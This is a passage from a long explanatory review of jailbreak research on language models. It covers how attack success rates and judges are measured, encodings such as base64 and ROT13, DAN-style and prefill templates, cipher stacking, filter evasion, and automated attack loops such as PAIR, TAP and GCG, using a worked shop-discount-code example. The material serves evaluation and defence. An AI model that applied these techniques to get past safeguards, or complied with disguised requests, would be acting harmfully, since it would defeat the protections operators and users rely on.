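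False positives do much more damage when the attacker has several tries, since one mistaken verdict is enough for the goal to count. Take a target that always refuses and a judge that wrongly passes 10% of refusals. If its errors are independent, the ASR after ten judged attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%,

for a target that never fails. Even an error rate of 1% produces an ASR of 39.5% after 50 attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate.

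Assuming that the judge's errors are independent is pessimistic. A judge that misclassifies a certain refusal will probably do so again, and if its errors always fell on the same goals, the ASR would stay at 10%. Best-of-N is probably closer to the independent case, because its scrambled prompts produce varied and sometimes odd replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that Best-of-N benefits disproportionately from false positives. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every reply that their judge flagged, so judge error can't explain much of their 78%, though they counted replies with partial information as successes.

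Estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The audit found that the average judge was only slightly better than chance.

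Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of replies. The auditors had people label only replies that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, then tested other judges on them. This leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Mu's first set includes refusals, and its second leaves them out but covers a single target. Mu's figures are probably the better guide for someone who sends one request per goal. The audit is more relevant to someone who generates thousands of replies and keeps those a judge flags as harmful, because this selects for replies that fool judges.

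Judges can also miss real successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a specialised classifier and three general language models on 596 labelled replies. The classifier found 97% of the harmful replies, while the language models found between 6% and 65%. A red team using the worst of these judges would report a very low attack success rate even if many of its attacks had worked.

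A tester can correct for known error rates by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example above, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) recovers the true 5%. This correction works for single attempts, and only if the tester has measured both rates on replies from the same target and attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision (the share of its reported successes that are real). It also advises collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first.

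### Replies that comply but are useless

Sometimes the judge works as intended but the success criterion is flawed. Many early jailbreak papers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. By that criterion, if the shop's assistant answers "Of course, here is the staff code you wanted" and then gives the opening hours, the attack counts as a success even though the customer didn't get the code.

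Souly and colleagues became suspicious of this criterion when they tried to reproduce a 2023 result. Yong and colleagues had reported a 43% ASR on GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic. Souly and colleagues got replies too, but most were vague or incoherent. They then built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden questions with checkable answers and a judge that scores each reply as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

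"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and for how convincing it is, and the formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that complies but contains nothing specific or convincing.

StrongREJECT compared its judge with others on 1,361 replies that people had rated on the same scale. A judge that searched for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did on average, nearly half the scale. StrongREJECT's judge scored them 0.01 higher. In Mu's comparison two years later, it still came second, behind JADES.

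Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks get so many bad answers because the disguise makes the model both more willing to answer and less able to. To test ability where willingness played no part, they applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden questions for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals elsewhere tended to lower the quality of the answers. A model may fail to refuse a request in an encoding such as base64 because it only partly understands the request, in which case it can't answer it well either.

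The choice of criterion can greatly change the results. Nguyen and colleagues tested, on three small open models, an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic and three other less common languages. Its ASR was the highest of eight attacks (96.0%) when judged by refusal phrases, but the lowest (2.7%) when judged by StrongREJECT's criteria. Of the 50 replies they read from one model, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

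They also sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. In their main test, with a single reply, the model had refused them all. After 100 replies, the ASR was 100% when judged by refusal phrases and 50% by StrongREJECT's criteria, while one author's informal reading put it at about 42%. Half of the apparent success therefore depends on the criterion, but much of the rest seems real, and a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. Nguyen and colleagues applied StrongREJECT's criteria with a different language model from the one Souly and colleagues had checked against human judgments, so the 50% figure calls for some caution.

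A stricter success criterion isn't always better. An insulting message does harm without being specific or convincing, and a discount code is either right or wrong. When usefulness matters, reporting results at two thresholds is more informative than choosing one. Zhang and colleagues did this for an attack on Llama-3.1-8B, which achieved 67 of 100 goals by the usual standard, but only 24 of those produced details someone could act on.

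### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR must be a valid measurement of its probability. In practice they ask testers to

- define what they are measuring, including what counts as a success
- aggregate attempts in a way that supports the claim they want to make
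- check that answering each prompt on the list really would be a failure
- report the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack, and correct for them if they differ much

A matched baseline helps with the second of these. If an attack gets five replies per goal, Nguyen and colleagues recommend that the tester also send the plain request five times in one baseline and once in another. Even then, the attack may have used more computation. The same conditions apply to conversations, where the number of turns, retries and deleted refusals all affect the budget.

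Meeting all of this is a lot of work, and Chouldechova and colleagues concede that not every red team needs to. Some exercises exist only to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for, and a single genuine example is enough for that. If the shop's assistant gives away the staff discount code even once in ten thousand attempts, the owner should change the code and fix the assistant.

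## Fixed encodings, templates and their combinations

A static strategy ignores the target's replies, so the tester can prepare every message in advance. This means static attacks require few resources and are easy to repeat. If the online shop sends its assistant the same 100 messages in March and in June, it can attribute any large change in the results to the assistant.

Most static strategies are either encodings or templates. An encoding disguises the request, and the target model must recover the original. A template surrounds a readable request with text that makes a refusal less likely.

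### One question in four disguises

Suppose the shop's assistant sits behind a keyword filter that blocks any message containing the word "shop". The rule is unrealistic, but it lets us show how each disguise changes a harmless question.

| Disguise | What the customer sends |
|---|---|
| None | When does the shop open? |
| Base64 | V2hlbiBkb2VzIHRoZSBzaG9wIG9wZW4/ |
| ROT13 (moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet) | Jura qbrf gur fubc bcra? |
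| Leetspeak (swaps letters for similar digits) | Wh3n d035 7h3 5h0p 0p3n? |
| Look-alike characters | Whеn dоеs thе shор ореn? |

The filter compares each message's characters with its list, so it blocks only the first message. The last message looks the same as the first to a person, but its e's, o's and p's are Cyrillic letters. A computer stores the Latin o as number 111 and the Cyrillic one as number 1086.

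Adding the encoded forms of "shop" to the list works for ROT13 but not for base64. Base64 converts three characters at a time, so a word's encoded form depends on its position in the message. On its own, "shop" becomes c2hvcA==, which does not appear in the table. The filter would have to decode the message first, which would require guessing which encoding was used.

After the filter, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the numbered pieces that a language model works with. The plain question probably becomes six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The disguised versions become more tokens, and stranger ones, many only two or three characters long.

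The model receives only the token numbers. Unless the application provides a decoding tool, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about how the tokens of encoded text correspond to ordinary words. Whether it can decode the text varies a lot by encoding and model.

### Templates

A template is a fixed text with a gap for the request. In role-play templates, the tester asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", and AIM were popular examples in 2023. In other templates, the tester tells the model that it is in a test mode or that the user has special authority. Fixed templates for prompt injection imitate instructions from the application's builder.

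A template has to work by affecting the model, because a keyword filter still receives the full request. The template may even make filtering easier, since a long text that thousands of people have copied from the same website is easy to recognise.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why such attacks work, and much of the later research builds on them.

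Some attacks exploit what researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set the first two objectives against the third. For instance, the attacker may instruct the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic yes. A refusal straight after that opening would be very unusual, so the model's training to continue text plausibly favours an answer.

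The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model learns base64 from the web, but its developer has probably never shown it an example of refusing a request in base64. The model can then follow such a request without its refusal training taking effect.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, and labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table shows some of the results.

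| Attack | GPT-4: answered | GPT-4: unclear | Claude v1.3: answered | Claude v1.3: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 62% | 3% | 91% |
| Base64 for request and answer | 34% | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| Instruction to open agreeably | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ban on typical refusal phrases | 25% | 3% | 16% | 0% |
| AIM role-play | 75% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
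| Agreeable opening, ban and base64 together | 56% | 9% | 66% | 16% |
| The same with demands about style, format and content | 94% | 3% | 81% | 12% |

Each request counts for about three percentage points, so small differences mean little. But the strongest combination did about as well on 317 other requests that the researchers hadn't looked at while designing the attacks (93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude). All three models are long obsolete, so these percentages don't describe current models.

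The evidence for competing objectives is fairly direct. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with "Hello!", success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the ban on refusal phrases, so that it invited the model to apologise, success fell from 25% to zero. Both results show that extra instructions weren't enough by themselves.

Wei and colleagues had less evidence for mismatched generalisation, because the companies don't publish their safety training data. One of their results fits the simplest version of this explanation somewhat poorly. Encoding only the request in base64 succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4, and encoding only the answer 6%, but encoding both succeeded 34% of the time. If the safety training just hadn't covered base64 requests, encoding the answer as well shouldn't have mattered so much. They suggest that what the model has already written of its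 answer influences whether it refuses, which is close to competing objectives.

### Decoding and refusal

Mismatched generalisation can still be tested from outside. If it is right, an encoding helps the attacker only when the target can decode it and the refusal training didn't reach it. For an encoded request,

ASR = d × c,

where d is the share of requests that the target decodes correctly and c is the share of those that it then carries out. For a plain request d is 1, and c is close to zero if the safety training is good. An encoding is worthwhile if it raises c by more than it lowers d.

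ROT13 attacks in 2023 failed mostly because the model couldn't decode them. GPT-4 answered 5 of the 32 ROT13 requests, refused 7 and gave unclear replies to 20. Leaving out the unclear replies, it answered 42%, against 34% for base64. ROT13 therefore doesn't look like a worse disguise than base64 when the model replies clearly, though the sample is tiny and a model may refuse a message it hasn't understood. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the base64 requests because it couldn't read them. It gave unclear replies to 91% of them, although AIM worked on it 97% of the time.

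*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, a 2024 study of single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, asked models to write their answers in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places, and separately analyzed the requests that the model had understood. The cipher made no notable difference to the success rate over all requests, but nearly doubled it among those the model had understood.

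As models improve, d should rise towards 1 for more and more encodings. How c changes depends on whether developers extend refusal training to those encodings. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone wouldn't solve the problem, and guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 couldn't do reliably.

Training seems to have largely caught up with base64. *RoguePrompt* (Tafreshian, 2026) tested three commercial models with three tries per request. The models accepted 93.4% of plain base64 requests without a visible block, decoded 93.3% and carried out 16.8%, which puts c at about 18%. Decoding is hardly an obstacle now, and these models are protected mainly by refusing after they decode. The figure isn't strictly comparable with GPT-4's 34% in 2023, because the requests and the judge were different and GPT-4 had one try.

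Small open models are further behind in both respects. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the tested models could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode base64 either. The share of replies to base64 requests that scored above 0.3 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 was 20.9% for Qwen2.5-14B and 17.8% for Qwen2.5-32B.

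In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), most of the disguises tested made a prompt injection less successful than the undisguised text, which worked a little over 12% of the time. Base64 failed even on models with 8 billion parameters, which the paper interprets as a sign of better defences. But it may have failed on some of those models because they can't decode base64. The paper gives this explanation for the failure of binary code, which none of the tested models could decode.

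Comparisons across many models support the prediction. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its general resistance to jailbreaks, but less capable models resisted encoded jailbreaks better, apparently because they struggled to decode the requests. In another edition of the same benchmark, Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* describes larger models as generally safer, except against encoded jailbreaks.

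Answer quality also varies with the model's ability. Souly and colleagues had found that disguising a request tends to make the answer worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss on Claude models, partly with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard but harmless science questions. Complicated ciphers greatly reduced the accuracy of the less capable models, and the loss shrank gradually as capability rose. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not, and success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793). These results don't measure how often Opus 4.5 complies with harmful requests in a cipher, but if it did comply, the answer would probably be about as good as usual.

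### Filters that can't read the message

A content filter also has to decode the message, but it is often a much smaller model than the one it protects. Wei and colleagues warned about this gap in capability in 2023 and called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

In *Unread or Unenforced*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests in 19 disguises. When the disguise was a genuine cipher, neither filter blocked more than 2 requests in 100. This result doesn't show whether a filter failed to read the request, which would call for a decoding step, or read it and let it through, which would call for more safety training.

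To find out which had happened, they fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical test, to the filters' internal activity to tell harmful plain-text requests from harmless ones on the same topics. They then applied the probe unchanged to the disguised versions. If the probe detects harm but the filter's verdict is "safe", the internal activity contained the information and the filter didn't act on it. For text with invisible characters between the letters, this happened with 8% of requests on Llama Guard and 7% on WildGuard.

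The probe gave no usable reading for ciphers, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues report these cases as unmeasured. By an ordinary significance test, the probe seemed to work for 17 of the 19 disguises on one filter and 12 on the other. But the harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and the probe could score well from length alone. Controlling for length reduced these counts to 6 and 7, and a further check reduced them to 4 each.

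A better filter may not close the gap completely. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Fairoze and colleagues used this principle to build prompts that got past four commercial systems and fourteen open filters. Checking the reply as well, as Anthropic's classifiers do, gives the defence another chance to catch an attack, but a smaller one if the attacker has also asked for an encoded reply.

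### The cost of stacking

An attacker can apply one transformation to the output of another. With three layers, the message is

m = T₃(T₂(T₁(g))),

and the target has to undo the layers in the opposite order, starting with T₃. An example in Promptfoo's documentation applies base64 and then ROT13. A target that skips the ROT13 step and goes straight to the base64 gets nonsense. Mistakes also carry over from one layer to the next. A single wrong letter in the ROT13 step can spoil two characters of the original, and a missing one shifts everything after it.

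If the target decodes each layer correctly 90% of the time, independently, it recovers

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of messages with three layers, and 53% with six. So an extra layer has to earn its place by making refusal less likely. Suppose the target carries out 30% of the requests that it decodes from a single layer, for an ASR of 27%. With a second layer, d falls to 81%, and the ASR improves only if the target now carries out more than a third of what it decodes. The real chances are unlikely to be independent, since a model that handles one layer well is probably good at the next, but the trade-off remains.

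This predicts that success should rise with the number of layers and then fall, and that better decoders should peak later. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) found this pattern on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with stacks of one to six ciphers. The share of requests the model recovered fell steadily with each added cipher. The ASR peaked at two ciphers when the model answered directly, and at three, above 65%, when it reasoned in writing first. Reasoning seemed to help the model refuse with one cipher, but made it more vulnerable with two or more.

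*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) tested newly invented ciphers and also found that attack success depended on the model's ability to decode. GPT-3.5 struggled to decode the ciphers. GPT-4o was the only model tested that could handle several layers of encoding, and layering raised the ASR against it from 40% to 78%.

Neither result shows that stacking is a good strategy on average. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) implemented 20 reversible transformations, from base64 to spoonerisms, and automatically combined them at random. There are 7,220 possible sequences of two or three different transformations, including some that make no sense. Each prompt explained its sequence step by step with a harmless example sentence, which presumably made decoding easier.

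A single random composition had a low ASR on every model. When each goal was tried with 25 compositions and counted as a success if any of them worked, the ASR ranged from 83.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91.2% on Claude 3 Opus. Trying the 20 single transformations in turn did about as well. Huang concludes that a random composition is, on average, roughly as effective as a single encoding. The gain came from the number and variety of attempts, much as with Best-of-N. The attack is also static, like Best-of-N, although Huang calls it adaptive.

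Choosing the compositions carefully works better than drawing them at random. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language in which every attack is a chain of text transformations, including templates. In each round, a language model read 15 earlier attacks and proposed 20 new ones. The system tried each proposal on five harmful requests and kept those that scored above average as examples for later rounds. The best attacks succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4o and 90% on Llama-3-70B. Across six models, they beat the best published attacks by 10 to 50 percentage points.

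Doumbouya and colleagues also found that the ASR generally rose with the number of transformations in an attack. I would treat this as only weak evidence against the idea that stacking transformations makes attacks less effective.

The search kept building on attacks that had already worked, so the longer chains were mostly extensions of successful shorter ones. Five requests per attack is also very few, and the judge was right about only 72% of the replies it labelled harmful. The winning attacks rarely worked as well on other models, which suggests the search had found weaknesses of one target rather than generally strong combinations.

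### Combining instructions

Combining instructions adds no decoding work, because the target can read all of them. The large gains in the 2023 table came mostly from such combinations, with base64 as the only encoding.

A fair test of a combined attack is to compare it with trying its parts separately. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of requests, the ban on refusal phrases on 25% and base64 on 34%. If these results were independent, at least one of the three would have succeeded on 61% of requests, slightly more than the 56% for all three in one message. On Claude v1.3, the same calculation gives 48%, against 66% for the combination. The parts probably tended to succeed on the same easy requests, so the true figures for separate tries would be lower. Even so, some of the apparent benefit of combining could come from giving the attacker three chances at once.

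Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, reported an increase from 14.3% to 71.4% on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Their full template combined a comparison of good and bad answers, an expert role and a request that the model rate its own answer. It did just as well without the expert role. They think the extra tasks overload the model's reasoning about safety, but they didn't measure this.

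The reported rates are also weaker evidence than they appear. The test had 70 prompts in seven categories, and the rates are the shares of categories in which the attack succeeded, one in seven against five in seven. A difference of four categories is suggestive at best. Shida and colleagues report no results for the expert role or the self-rating alone, so it isn't clear how much either contributes.

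Promptfoo apparently lists Composite Jailbreaks as dynamic because the tool makes repeated attempts. By default, it keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out, which Promptfoo treats as typical of dynamic strategies. Unless the target's replies also influence the next combination, the estimated gain of 60–80% is a result of static attacks with a larger budget.

Promptfoo's Layer strategy lets testers build their own chains. Promptfoo lists it separately and gives its ASR increase as "Cumulative", but the gains from each layer don't necessarily add up. If a target can read base64 but can't undo ROT13, adding ROT13 to a base64 attack would turn a modest gain into none.

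### Whether developers patch old attacks

According to Promptfoo, static strategies are "easy to detect and often patched in the foundation models". The refusal of most base64 requests in 2026 looks like such a patch, and so does Claude v1.3's complete resistance to role-play attacks in 2023. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained that model to refuse harmful role-play. The patch was crude, since the model also refused a harmless control question in the same role-plays. Other attacks still succeeded, with at least one of 28 working for each of the 32 requests.

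Developers can also restrict an attacker's account instead of defending against a particular attack. While Doumbouya and colleagues were running their search, Anthropic noticed the harmful content and added extra filters to their account. The final results for Claude 3 Sonnet (44%) and Claude 3 Haiku (82%) include the effect of those filters.

Some developers, however, don't routinely patch known jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The model blocked every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded on 100% of requests without any changes. The jailbreak is a template that simulates a test mode, and the researchers estimated the attacker's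 effort at about 15 minutes.

Two further attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. In one, which took about 45 minutes to develop, the attacker invented a user with special authorisation. The other, a prefill attack, took about 150 minutes. Some services let the caller write the beginning of the model's answer, and the attacker used this to insert a fake safety assessment that approved the request. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

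DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a new model, and its developer could have trained it against a jailbreak that was already public. The tests also went through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter at any time. Struppek and colleagues correctly point out that nobody can patch downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but that doesn't explain this result.

Six months later, FAR.AI got a similar result on another Chinese model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time. This is a stronger version of the agreeable opening from 2023, because the attacker writes the agreement instead of persuading the model to begin with it. Competing objectives would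 predict that the model tends to continue from that opening.

Other developers have made such attacks much harder. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI compared four leading models in July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. It jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

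FAR.AI's figures for DeepSeek and Kimi describe attacks that worked, so they don't show how a typical old template would perform. Most templates in circulation may well fail on both models, but an attacker needs only one that works and can then use it for every request. A low average ASR over a library of static attacks can hide a complete failure of the model's safeguards. If one of 50 templates always works and the others never do, the average ASR is 2%, but the share of goals achieved by at least one template is 100%. For static attacks, it makes sense to report each template's result as well as the average.

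An attack also works only where the attacker has the access it needs. The shop's customers type into a chat window and can't write the start of the assistant's answer, so they can't use a prefill. The old DeepSeek jailbreak needs only the user's message, so a customer could have pasted it into the chat if the shop had built its assistant on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

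## Refinement by an attacker model

When a template fails, the target's reply often contains a clue to why. A dynamic strategy uses that clue to refine the attack. It proposes a message, sends it to the target, scores the reply, and revises the message, repeating until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

### PAIR

The best-known loop is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) presented in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*.

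1. The attacker model writes a message. Its instructions state the goal, give examples, and name one of three approaches to use: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority.
2. The target receives that message, without any history, and replies.
3. The judge reads the message and the reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. After a 0, the program adds the message, the reply and the score to the attacker's own conversation. The attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve and then a new message.

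The loop ends when the judge returns a 1 or after a set number of rounds. Chao and colleagues ran 30 loops per goal with at most three rounds each, so the limit was 90 messages. At least a third of PAIR's messages are therefore first tries that use no feedback, and no message is revised more than twice.

| Target | Goals achieved (of 100) | Messages per success, as reported | Messages per success, counting failed goals |
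|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 56.0 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | – | – |

The last column follows from the other two if every failed goal used all 90 messages. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title covers only the goals on which PAIR succeeded, but a red team also uses queries on the goals that fail. Claude Instant takes fewer queries to attack than GPT-4 in the third column, but over twenty times as many in the fourth, which includes those failures.

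Jailbreaking Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost about three cents on average. All of these target models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

### A loop against the discount code

Suppose a tester runs such a loop against the online shop's assistant, with the staff discount code as the goal.

| Try | What the attacker asks about | What the assistant replies | What the reply suggests |
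|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The staff code | It can't share staff codes, but there is a newsletter offer | A staff code exists, and the assistant has orders about it |
| 2 | All of the shop's discounts | A list of public offers, with a note that it leaves out staff discounts | General questions get an answer, but the order still applies |
| 3 | What the shop's codes look like | A short word followed by two digits | The assistant will describe codes that it won't repeat |
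| 4 | The staff code's format in more detail | A description that includes the code itself | Nothing more to learn: the judge returns 1 and the loop stops |

The attacker needed the third reply to plan the fourth question. But it can also draw the wrong lesson from a reply, because the target's replies vary from one run to the next. Suppose the first message works one time in five. It has an 80% chance of failing on the first try, and the attacker then drops it because of the refusal. Sending the same message ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

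### Branching and pruning

PAIR follows a single line of revisions in each loop, so one bad revision can spoil the rest. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which lets the line branch. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every message it is working on, and an evaluator model deletes the variations in which the request has changed. In the shop example, it would delete a question about the newsletter discount, which would get a friendly answer but no staff code.

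The target replies to the remaining variations, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. The search ends if a reply scores 10. Otherwise, TAP keeps the ten messages with the highest scores and starts the next round from them. It runs for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per round and no deletions.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two on 50 harmful requests, with the small model Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge.

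| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: messages | TAP: success | TAP: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

These averages appear to include failed goals, so they aren't comparable with the messages per success that Chao and colleagues reported. PAIR's average of exactly 60 on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, suggests that it had a limit of 60 messages. TAP's settings allow about 340 before any deletions. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded more often but sent twice as many messages, so it's hard to say which method is better there. On the three OpenAI models, TAP did better with fewer messages. The count leaves out the variations that TAP wrote and deleted, and the evaluator's work.

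Mehrotra and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again to see which part mattered. Without the check for off-topic variations, success fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of messages more than doubled, to 55.4. Off-topic messages can fill the ten places and push out useful ones. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search up to 40 times per goal.

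That second result is weaker evidence for branching than it seems, because many of the unbranched searches in the comparison ended almost immediately. An average of 33.1 messages over as many as 40 searches means that the unsuccessful ones typically sent only one or two messages each. With a single variation per round, one off-topic message presumably ends the search. Part of the benefit of branching may therefore just be that the search can continue after a bad variation.

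### Searching with gradients

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) also revises its message in a loop, but it uses no attacker model and doesn't need the target's replies. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker leaves the request g as it is and adds a suffix s, a short string of tokens. The aim is to make the model open its answer with a particular agreeable phrase y, on the expectation that it will then carry on and comply. The search minimises the loss

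L(s) = −log P(y | g, s),

which is small when the model is likely to begin with y.

GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each possible token replacement would lower the loss, because testing every token in every position would take far too long. It then samples a few hundred replacements at random from the promising ones, computes the exact loss for each, keeps the best one and repeats. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, 500 rounds with 512 candidates each came to 256,000 evaluations per goal and took 1.8 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

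Computing either the gradient or the exact probability of y requires the model's weights. With them, the attacker can measure progress that doesn't show in the model's replies. If a new token raises the probability of the agreeable opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss falls by half, but a customer in the chat window would see a refusal and PAIR's judge would return 0 both times.

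Without the weights, an attacker has to search on other models and hope that the suffix transfers. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models, over many requests at once, then tried them on commercial models. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the suffixes transferred so well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

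GCG's early success in transferring suffixes between models didn't last. When Mehrotra and colleagues tested 50 suffixes that worked on Vicuna, none worked on GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus. They suggest that developers had updated their models against GCG, and that gibberish transfers less well than meaningful text. By comparison, of the 49 messages TAP found for Vicuna, 7 worked on GPT-4 and 20 on GPT-4o.

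GCG's published results also vary a good deal with how people measure them. Mehrotra and colleagues list 54% on Llama-2-7B, a figure they took from an earlier version of the PAIR paper. The July 2024 version gives 2% for the same model, with different goals and a different judge.

### Memory, training and automated design

PAIR carries nothing over from one goal to the next. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) describes an attacker that builds a library of strategies to use on later goals. In a warm-up stage, it attacks a list of requests and logs every message, reply and score. It then picks two logged attempts at random. If the second scored higher, another language model summarises what improved the score, and the summary goes into the library.

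Hu and colleagues tested AutoDAN-Turbo and PAIR on the same goals with the same attacker model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the same number of calls to it. Against GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 91.0% of goals and PAIR on 56.5%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 37.5% and PAIR on 28.0%.

An attacker can also use memory within a single goal. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single verdict with several probability scores, which give the attacker some indication of what is wrong with a message. The attack switches between strategies and can return to its best earlier attempt. With only 10 messages per goal, it averaged 89.8% over five open models and two sets of requests, ahead of existing automated attacks. The gain could come from the richer scores, the switching or the returns to earlier attempts.

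Another option is to train the attacker model itself. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the attacker for each message that gets a harmful reply and adjusts the model's weights to make similar messages more likely. The usual problem is that the attacker finds one kind of message that works and then writes little else. *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming* (Raheja, Pochhi and Curie, 2024), a survey, covers several such systems and lists remedies such as an additional reward for novelty.

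Hu and colleagues measured this trade-off by training Gemma 3 on pairs of its own successful and unsuccessful messages. Its success rate against a small Llama model rose from 21.1% to 56.2%, while the number of distinct topics in a sample of its successful messages fell slightly, from 196 to 182. When they first removed near-duplicates from the training data, the success rate was 52.5% and the number of topics rose to 346. Removing near-duplicates therefore seems very worthwhile for a red team that wants to find many weaknesses.

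They also retrained the target to refuse the attacks they had found. Two rounds of this lowered the untrained attacker's success rate from 21.1% to 13.7%. The success rate of an attacker they retrained after every round fell proportionally less, from 48.4% to 39.4%.

People designed the search in all of these systems. *Claudini* (2026) gave that job to AI agents such as Claude Code. The agents received more than 30 published white-box methods, most of them related to GCG, and a program that scored new ones at a fixed amount of computation. They repeatedly wrote a method, tested it and used the result to write the next.

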